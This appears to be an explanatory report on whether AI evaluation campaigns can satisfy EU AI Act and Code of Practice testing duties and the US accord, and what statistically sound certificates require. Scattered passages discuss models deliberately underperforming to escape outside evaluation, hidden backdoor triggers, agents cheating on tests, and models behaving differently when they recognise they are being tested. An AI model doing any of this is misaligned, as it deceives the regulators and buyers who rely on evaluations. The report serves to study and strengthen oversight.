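Companies can usually choose whether to enter a campaign, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to letting outsiders run tests. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. A company would have a much stronger reason to enter a campaign like the one LNE and Inria planned if the result counted towards one of these commitments.

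### The duty to test

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

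Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The companies must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The article sets no minimum score and does not require an outside tester.

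A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Providers that follow neither the code nor a harmonised standard must convince the Commission that their own approach is adequate.

### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office test a model itself. The office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if documents and other information have not settled the question. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and providers that refuse access may be fined.

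The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may demand any access appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, including access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its source code and the computers that host it. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, a power that MLCommons lacks when it sends AILuminate's hidden prompts to a developer's servers. In urgent cases with initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

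Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the Act's amended timetable. The dates for general-purpose models are as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties, including those in Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine their providers |
| 10 August 2026 | The implementing regulation on evaluations |
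| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply |

In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The law firm Steptoe points out that the change did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

### When the Code calls for an outside evaluator

The detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code is voluntary, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the Code must assess its model's systemic risks before release. It must always consider four risks and also look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear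 weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, the company has to run its own tests and have qualified, independent outsiders run tests too. There are two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to that risk. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment. The company needs to know the reference well, and must have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

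- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence for the second condition unless the tests are large. Suppose each model correctly answers 70% of its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points for each score and 2.9 for the difference between them, so the new model could be more than five points better than the reference without the test showing it. Narrowing the 95% interval for the difference to one point either way would require about 16,000 questions per model, or fewer if both answered the same ones. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such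 uncertainty but does not specify the width.

In a campaign, a developer usually wants the highest possible score, but under this exception a low score can spare it an outside evaluation. An organiser whose results were used for this purpose would have to watch for models that underperform, whether because of poor prompts or deliberately.

The second exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then consider the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking a release, but it also lets a company release a risky model that no outsider has tested, as long as it justifies the lack of outside testing in its report to the AI Office.

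### Access, time and resources

Companies that sign the Code commit to giving outside evaluators adequate resources, much like those of their internal teams:

- **Access:** where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards
- **Information:** the standing instructions given to the model, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate
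- **Time:** enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases
- **Support:** enough computing power for long or repeated runs, and engineering help to find bugs that lower the scores

Testing a version without safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer may still have dangerous knowledge, which someone could get by bypassing or removing the safeguards.

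In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators should also look inside the model. They say that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs are in effect asking a machine whether it is safe. For example, an evaluator with access to gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, may be able to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model behave differently. Ordinary prompts would reveal the backdoor only if someone happened to use the phrase.

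But deeper access also gives thieves and spies more opportunities. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but consider them unfeasible for now, and propose technical and legal protections for remote work. The Code largely lets the company decide how to balance access against security. The company must provide "adequate" access but may limit it for security reasons, and an evaluator could easily disagree with the company about what is adequate.

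The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. This rule would protect secret test questions better than MLCommons's request to developers, although evaluators using the company's servers would still have to trust it to comply.

After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

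### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Appendix 3 of the Code requires every evaluation in the full risk assessment, internal or external, to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test as it was run. The Code's examples of supporting evidence include large samples, repeated runs, inspection of the model's answers and measures to keep test data out of training. Inspection matters because the software that processes the answers can distort the score. In the government institutes' first joint test, Singapore's initial score for Llama was about six points too low because of how its software cut off and read the answers.

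A test result has external validity if it is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Evaluators can support external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. If an agent recognises that it is in a simulation, as one appeared to in the institutes' third exercise, this weakens external validity even if the evaluators score every answer correctly.

Reproducibility means that someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and code, so a campaign could meet the requirement even if its questions are secret.

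The Code also requires evaluators to use elicitation methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse the model, and to reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a cyberattack at each independent attempt, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while an attacker who makes 100 has an 87% chance. A test that gives every model the same small number of attempts may therefore compare models fairly but fail to detect a dangerous ability.

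### Who may evaluate

Under the Code, an independent evaluator is a person or legal entity that does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and that reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. To be qualified, the evaluator also needs expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. France's INESIA has no legal personality, so a company would have to appoint one of INESIA's members, such as LNE.

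These definitions leave much unclear, such as how large a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. The AI Office has been consulting specialists, but slowly. It held an online workshop on evaluation methods on 13 December 2024, which its *Call for evaluators* presented as a chance for research groups to help shape the field. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations took part. A second workshop followed in Brussels on 28 April 2025.

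Participants in either workshop could agree to join the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, which works on aligning evaluation methods with the Act and the Code. Because membership shows only that an organisation attended a workshop and agreed to join, it is not evidence that the AI Office has checked the organisation's competence and cannot replace accreditation.

In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on the requirements, including independence and qualifications, that evaluators hired under the Code should meet (*Call for participants*, 2026). The workshop was tentatively planned for 15 July. Article 55 had applied to companies for ten months when the invitation went out.

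The call excluded the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. The implementing regulation of 20 July set the rules for those experts. Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, and a provider can object to an appointment.

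The Commission weighs a recent contract as one factor, but the contract does not automatically disqualify an evaluator. It could still cause difficulty for a laboratory like LNE, which earns much of its income from commercial testing. The organisations most experienced in testing advanced models are also likely to have worked for the companies that make them.

Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. Companies would then not have to judge each evaluator's competence themselves, and would find it harder to claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

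### The proposed standards taskforce

Before the Code existed, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent EU body of independent researchers to maintain standards for evaluations. It could work within the scientific panel, whose tasks already include developing evaluation methods, or within the Act's advisory forum, where the European standards organisation CEN has a permanent seat.

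Paskov and colleagues wanted a standing body because fixed rules could do harm in a field that changes quickly. Test questions leak into training data, models gain new abilities, and researchers find better ways to elicit them. A standard that named particular benchmarks might soon require companies to run useless tests.

They proposed four goals for evaluations. Three of them, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, became requirements in the Code, with very similar definitions. The Code does not require the fourth, portability, which means that different organisations can easily run an evaluation on their own equipment, for example because it comes as software that works with any model.

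Portability would be especially useful for comparing laboratories. Korea and Singapore, for example, got very different scores for the same agents after building separate versions of the same test. Each result could still be reproducible under the Code's definition, which only requires consistency under the same conditions. If the institutes could have easily exchanged their tests, each could have run the other's version to find out how much of the gap came from the test itself.

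The Code does not provide for the taskforce either. It requires "state of the art" methods and leaves companies to keep up with them under the AI Office's supervision. The Code's chairs urged the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts. The Network of Evaluators could supply some of the expertise intended for the taskforce, but Paskov and colleagues wanted a vetted group responsible for updating the standards.

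### The American accord

The US government has taken a less formal approach. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

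The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

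The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. Until a company has its standards in place, an auditor can examine its practices but may have no agreed requirements to judge them against. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet the December commitment by signing a contract with an auditor.

The published deadlines also omit most of what the Code specifies for evaluators, including model access, testing time and the criteria for independence. An auditor in the ISO/IEC sense could confirm from documents and interviews alone that a company tests its models before release, without establishing whether those tests are any good. If each company writes its own minimum standards, six favourable audits will not mean that the six models are equally safe.

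### Could a campaign result count?

In the EU, Article 55 requires a company to assess and reduce risks, not only to measure performance, so a campaign score alone would not show that the company complies. Under the Code, which has no common pass mark, each company defines its own risk levels, explains why they are adequate, and decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A campaign could more plausibly provide the outside evaluation that the Code requires before release. The usual format would have to change considerably.

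| | Outside evaluation under the Code | Typical campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks | General or specialised tasks, such as translation |
| Timing | Before release | A fixed date, often with models already on the market |
| Version tested | Includes one with few safeguards, where appropriate | Usually the public product |
| Elicitation | At least as strong as a likely attacker's | Often the same basic set-up for every model |
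| Result | Evidence for a decision about risk | Scores or a ranking |

AILuminate is closer to the Code in subject, since the hazards it tests include indiscriminate weapons. But it measures how often a chatbot gives a prohibited answer to a single prompt, while the Code covers the risk that a model would make an attack significantly easier. That risk depends on how accurate and useful the model's answers are over a long conversation.

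Timing is the hardest problem to fix. A company that finishes a model on a random date will wait six months on average for the next edition of a yearly campaign, and few companies would delay a release that long. To solve this, the organiser would have to offer the same tests throughout the year, with enough secret questions to replace those that developers have seen. It would also have to test unreleased models in confidence and retest them after major changes. The campaign would then look more like a permanent testing service with a public comparison once a year.

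Ordinary campaign results could still be useful under the Code, which lists public leaderboards and community-run evaluations as examples of monitoring after release. Providers must also gather information beyond their own tests, such as what competing models can do. If a campaign found that a model already on the market was unexpectedly good at hacking, the provider might have to update its risk assessment, and the scientific panel could consider alerting the AI Office.

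Under the American accord, a campaign score could not replace the auditor each company has promised to hire. An auditor could use the score as evidence that a control works, for example by comparing how often a model helps with cyberattacks when its safety filter is on and when it is off. The comparison could produce a pass or a fail only if the company's minimum standards included a limit, such as no more than one harmful answer per 1,000 attack prompts.

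## What a campaign's result can and cannot certify

An auditor or buyer can rely on a campaign's result only for what the organiser states it shows, and organisers differ a lot in what they are willing to state. The table below compares the main campaigns described so far with two newer ones.

NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them without showing the data to developers. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on research mathematics. In its October 2026 evaluation, 30 experts graded anonymised solutions from five systems.

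| Campaign and organiser | Object tested | Who runs it | Secrecy | Frequency | Statement issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Recognition Evaluation (NIST) | Voice-detection systems | Entrants | Entrants get the data without the answers | Repeated since 1996 | Scores, no endorsement |
| TREC (NIST) | Search and report-writing systems | Entrants | Assessors judge relevance after the runs | Yearly | Scores on that year's topics |
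| WMT | Translation systems | Entrants, or the organisers for models they add | Recent texts, released for the test | Yearly | Ranking with ties |
| EvalLLM challenges (AMIAD and partners) | Systems for specialised French tasks | Entrants | Short test window | Yearly since 2024 | Results for each task |
| NIST GenAI text challenges | Text generators and detectors | Entrants in 2024, NIST in the next challenge | Hidden labels in 2024, hidden test data next time | Irregular | Scores, no endorsement |
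| Joint tests (government AI institutes) | Language models and agents | The institutes | Partly public tests | Three from 2024 to 2025 | Comparison of methods |
| AILuminate (MLCommons) | Chatbots, including their filters | MLCommons | Hidden prompts, reused | Irregular new versions | Safety grade |
| AITE (NIST) | Vision-language models at first | NIST | Data hidden from developers | Began in 2026 | Comparative scores |
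| First Proof | AI systems that write proofs | First Proof | Full record public after grading | Three batches by October 2026 | Grades and referee reports |
| LLM Olympiad (proposal) | Models and systems | Organisers, or developers' servers for closed models | Sealed until after the exam | Yearly, if it goes ahead | Score for each task, ranking |
| LNE–Inria campaign (plan) | General-purpose models | Not announced | Not announced | "Recurring" | To "certify the performance" |

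AILuminate is the only existing campaign in the table that sorts systems into published grades. An organiser can also vouch for less when entrants run their own systems, as at TREC. It can attest to the score of the outputs it received, but not to how the entrants produced them.

### A statement that an organiser could sign

The strongest statement that a well-run campaign can support has this form:

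**Model version V, under protocol P, scored S with uncertainty U on item set T on date D.**

Suppose a laboratory has written 2,000 questions about commercial contracts. It could attest that version 4.1 of a model, with a fixed prompt and no tools, answered 92% of them correctly on 10 March 2027, and that the 95% lower bound for the model's accuracy on such questions is 91.0%. The statement would be ambiguous if it left out the model version, the prompt and tool settings, the question set, the score, the date or the lower bound.

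A model's name and version may not be enough to identify V. Several companies can host the same downloadable model, and they may store its parameters less precisely to save memory. *Best Practice*, guidance that the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, warns that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. It advises evaluators to record the host, the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code.

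The protocol also has to cover technical failures. When the research organisation Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, 8 of the 48 problems ran into connection errors. Epoch generally marked these as wrong, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The effect on the ranking was probably small, since Grok 4 scored only 2%. But a model that gets 96% of contract questions right would score about 90% if 6% of its answers never arrived and the laboratory counted them as errors.

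The item set needs a version number because tests contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, or 42%, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of them. If a certificate named only "FrontierMath", readers would not know which version the model was tested on.

The date of an evaluation matters even if neither the model nor the questions change, because the answer key can become out of date. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute and published by ISED, gives the example of asking who the current prime minister of Canada is.

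### From a score to a threshold

A buyer may want to know whether the model gets at least 90% of such questions right. Only an overestimate would hurt this buyer, so the laboratory can use a one-sided bound:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the measured score and n is the number of questions. If the true accuracy is exactly 90%, this rule wrongly passes the model about 5% of the time. The table shows the result for a measured score of 92%.

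| Questions | 95% lower bound | Establishes "at least 90%"? | Chance of passing if the true accuracy is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 89.8% | No | Just under half |
| 500 | 90.0% | Barely | Just over half |
| 2,000 | 91.0% | Yes | About 94% |

With 400 questions, a developer whose model deserves the certificate would be more likely than not to fail. Developers therefore have a reason to want a large test or a second attempt. An organiser that allows repeated attempts has to make the bound stricter, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

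The calculation assumes that the questions are independent random draws from a defined population. Test authors rarely choose questions that way. They may pick the most interesting ones or write several about the same document. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined results for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found evidence of "local dependence", meaning that answers to some questions are related in ways that the models' general ability does not explain.

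Dependence of this kind reduces the amount of information in a test. If each document has m questions and the correlation between results on the same document is ρ, the effective number of questions is

n(eff) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the laboratory's 2,000 questions cover 100 contracts, with 20 questions on each, and ρ is 0.2. They then provide only as much information as about 417 independent questions. The lower bound falls from 91.0% to 89.8%, so the model no longer qualifies.

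### These questions, or questions like them

"At least 90%" is still ambiguous, because it could refer to the 2,000 questions in the test or to all questions of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all potential items similar to them.

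Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 368 of a benchmark's 400 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 92% with no uncertainty, so a laboratory could certify that it meets a 90% requirement on those questions. But its generalized accuracy has a lower bound of 89.8%, because another 400 questions might happen to include more that it cannot answer.

A less predictable model might have a 92% chance of answering each question correctly. Asking it every question ten times would give 4,000 useful results and raise the lower bound to 91.3% for both kinds of accuracy. Repeating questions would not help with the model that always gives the same answers.

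Real models are somewhere in between, and Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model to separate the two kinds of variation. In its simplest form, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

If a model's ability a is 3, it has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 1 and a 50% chance with difficulty 3. The analyst estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties from many models' results, then averages each model's chance of a correct answer over that spread to get its generalized accuracy.

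NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the approaches on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A campaign could therefore correctly rank one of them higher on its own questions even though a buyer with different questions would have no good reason to prefer it.

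The method can also expose problems with the test. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. On another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. When the same question was repeated, results varied more for the arguments than for the tables. The argument score would therefore gain more precision from extra runs, and the table score from extra questions.

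Whether to certify performance on the fixed set of problems or on the wider population of similar ones depends on how the result will be used. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends the fixed set for reporting a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population when the problems stand in for a range of tasks. Buyers usually care about the wider population, but no statistical model can establish which problems count as similar if the benchmark's designers never defined it. A laboratory could solve this by drawing a random sample from a register of 50,000 contracts and writing questions by a fixed procedure. Its claim would then cover that register, but not contracts in another country.

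### From the task to the ability

A developer would rather advertise that its model "understands contracts" than that it answered questions about them. The broader claim depends on construct validity, which a larger sample does not improve. If all 2,000 questions are multiple-choice, for instance, the test may show that a model can recognise the right clause in a list but not that it would notice a missing one.

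The network warns that automated grading favours abilities that machines can score easily, even when the evaluator wants to measure something else. It advises evaluators to define the ability before choosing a benchmark, state what they have excluded, and measure the ability's components separately.

Some tests fail at a more basic level because their tasks are flawed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found such tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, so a certificate based on such a test could reward inactivity.

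Public benchmarks also cover model capabilities unevenly. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities used under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to regulation, 61.6% concerned the tendency to state falsehoods as fact and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Developers and government institutes may test these abilities privately, but a campaign built from public benchmarks would produce no results on them.

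The grading can weaken the claim further. Suppose people find 90 of 100 answers acceptable, a judge model also accepts 90, and they agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts. This sounds reliable, but two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, the agreement between the judge model and people is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In this example, the judge model catches only five of the ten answers that people rejected. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's α, when scores decide deployment or compliance. In a sample of 55 papers on testing agents, 26 did not report chance-corrected agreement. The sample was not random, so the share may not hold for the whole field. A certifier could reasonably refuse results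 that don't report chance-corrected agreement.

Caban also proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. If these retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", 42% remains. Caban is right that errors accumulate, but the formula is too speculative to base a certificate on. Caban calls it a heuristic and could not measure the validity of the grading for any of the benchmarks examined.

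### What the model could have done

Even a valid test may miss part of what a model can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the benchmark's standard software, which is the same for all developers, the model scored 62.7% and cost $26,098 to run. With an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9% and cost $18,817.

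If two protocols give a model different scores, a certificate could accurately report either score alongside its protocol, but neither is the model's "true" ability. A success under fair conditions shows that the model can do a task, while a failure shows only that it did not do it in that set-up. It is therefore much easier for a campaign to support the claim that a model can solve at least 60% of a set of games than the claim that it can solve no more than 65%.

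This asymmetry is a problem for safety requirements. If a regulator required a model to solve fewer than 5% of a set of hacking tasks, careless testing would help the developer pass. The organiser would have to show that it had made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, and the certificate would still show only what that effort had achieved.

Elicitation also uses up test questions. The network wants evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on different items from those used for the final score, and says failing to do so is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 500 questions, only 100 to 150 would remain for the final test. A score of 92% on 125 questions has a lower bound of about 88.0%, so the model would not qualify. The network adds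 that a large test can set aside a smaller share for tuning, which is another reason for a certifying campaign to start with thousands of questions.

### From the test to use

Most campaigns reach commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which connects software to the model, but many customers use a chat window instead. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine benchmarks, asked each question five times, opened a new chat each time and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other.

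On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat products. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Adding approximate versions of the chat products' hidden instructions, or changing the settings, did not reliably remove the gap. It varied between products and tests, and Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the chat products ran exactly the same model. Even so, a buyer whose staff use the chat window should not assume that a 92% API score meets a 90% requirement, because a 3.4-point gap would lower it to 88.6%.

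The model itself may also treat a test differently from real work. The network warns that a model's behaviour may change when cues in the prompt suggest an evaluation, for example an office with no history or an oddly convenient set of files. This matters most for tests of behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 70% of the test prompts, its measured refusal rate is

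0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 90% = 96.3%

If the model mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it refuses about 90.5% of harmful requests in use. It would then accept more than twice the share of harmful requests that it accepted in the test. Collecting more test prompts would give a more precise estimate of the refusal rate under test, but it wouldn't correct for this difference.

Evaluators can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. The network asks them to report any such signs with the results and discuss how they affect validity. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and how to measure this is still an open research problem. A campaign can certify how a model behaved under test, but it has no established way to certify that the model would behave the same way when it believed nobody was testing it.

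More realistic tests can narrow the gap between a campaign's results and a model's performance in use. NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing with adversarial testing and field tests, in which people use the system in realistic situations (GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). In August 2026, NIST also published its TEVV-Athlon framework for assessments that an evaluator can adapt to a particular application. A hospital or bank can learn more about its own case from such tests, but the results are harder to compare across models and the tests cost more to repeat.

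### One year later

A correct result remains accurate for the date of the test, but it can quickly stop being useful. The developer may withdraw the tested version, or the test may stop separating good models from better ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how fast this can happen.

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By mid-July it was 6.3%, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI reported several later records in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

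| Model, in order of date | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last row uses the corrected set, which has 41 private problems, and Epoch had also raised the models' token budget tenfold in November 2025. These changes may account for part of the improvement, but the overall trend is clear. In a yearly campaign first held in July 2025, nearly every model would have scored at the bottom of the scale, and by the next edition, slightly more than a year later, the best model would have scored at the top.

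A near-perfect score on a small set like this also has limits as evidence. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, for a total of eight different problems. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 (97.6%), the one-sided formula above gives a lower bound of 93.6%, but that formula is unreliable for small samples with scores near 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 89%, so the score would not establish that the model can solve at least 90% of similar problems, even if the 41 were a random sample.

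Organisers can respond with harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the four other systems scored 0%. These scores leave developers room to improve, but few buyers need a system certified to solve open conjectures.

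First Proof uses new problems in each batch. OpenAI's entry correctly solved five of ten problems in the second batch and seven of ten in the third, while its cost fell from $117 to $36. Because the problems differed, the two extra solutions are only weak evidence of progress.

Saturation is less of a problem for a minimum requirement than for a ranking, because a test that all leading models pass can still catch a faulty new version. The certifier has to retest after every material change to a model and replace questions that developers may have trained on. It may also have to raise the pass mark as customers come to expect more.

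### What the published guidance covers

Two sets of official guidance now cover much of the work behind a statement about V, P, S, U, T and D. One is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST opened for comment from January to March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: one on defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, one on running the tests, and one on analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, their customers and third-party evaluators, and compliance is voluntary. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

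The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft for its own document. Australia's summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), is dated 24 July. The network has evaluators begin by stating why they are running a test and end by looking for errors in the results. Between those steps, they should

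- inspect test items and check that the difficulty suits the purpose
- estimate how many items they need, and ask each one several times
- start with small trial runs before paying for the full test
- keep complete records of the model's answers and the judge model's verdicts
- read transcripts for misunderstandings, refusals and cheating, such as searching for the answers online
- compare early results with published scores, in case the host is serving a degraded version of the model.

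The network also considers preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators agree on their method and aims before collecting data. For a certifier, this would include the pass mark and the decision rule.

Many of these recommendations would have caught faults in earlier joint tests, including the parsing errors that caused the first score gap between institutes. But they are voluntary advice, and an accreditation body could not easily check whether an evaluator had followed them. For example, the network asks for enough test items to give a reliable result but sets no maximum uncertainty. It also does not say what an evaluator with little money should do first.

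The document's exclusions matter just as much for a campaign. It does not cover building new tests, though a campaign with secret questions has to build them. It leaves out agents because their tools and software raise further questions, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of safeguards, even automated ones that count refusals. A laboratory that follows every recommendation would therefore still have no guidance from the network on a test like AILuminate.

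The network also excludes the interpretation of results. NIST's draft goes further, with a part on analysis and reporting, and NIST AI 800-3 supplies some of the statistics. None of this settles what score is good enough for a given use, which a certifier has to decide and defend. The Box Commons, a small organisation, asked NIST in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to address evaluation for certification explicitly, treat behavioural safety as a separate subject, and consider readers without technical training, since insurers and regulators increasingly use the results.

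### Help for buyers, or false comfort

Narrow certificates are useful because, without them, many buyers would rely on the developer's own figures, which may come from a favourable set-up. In a mild example, the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% without mentioning the adapter or the 62.7% under standard conditions. A certificate with a full protocol would make the difference visible.

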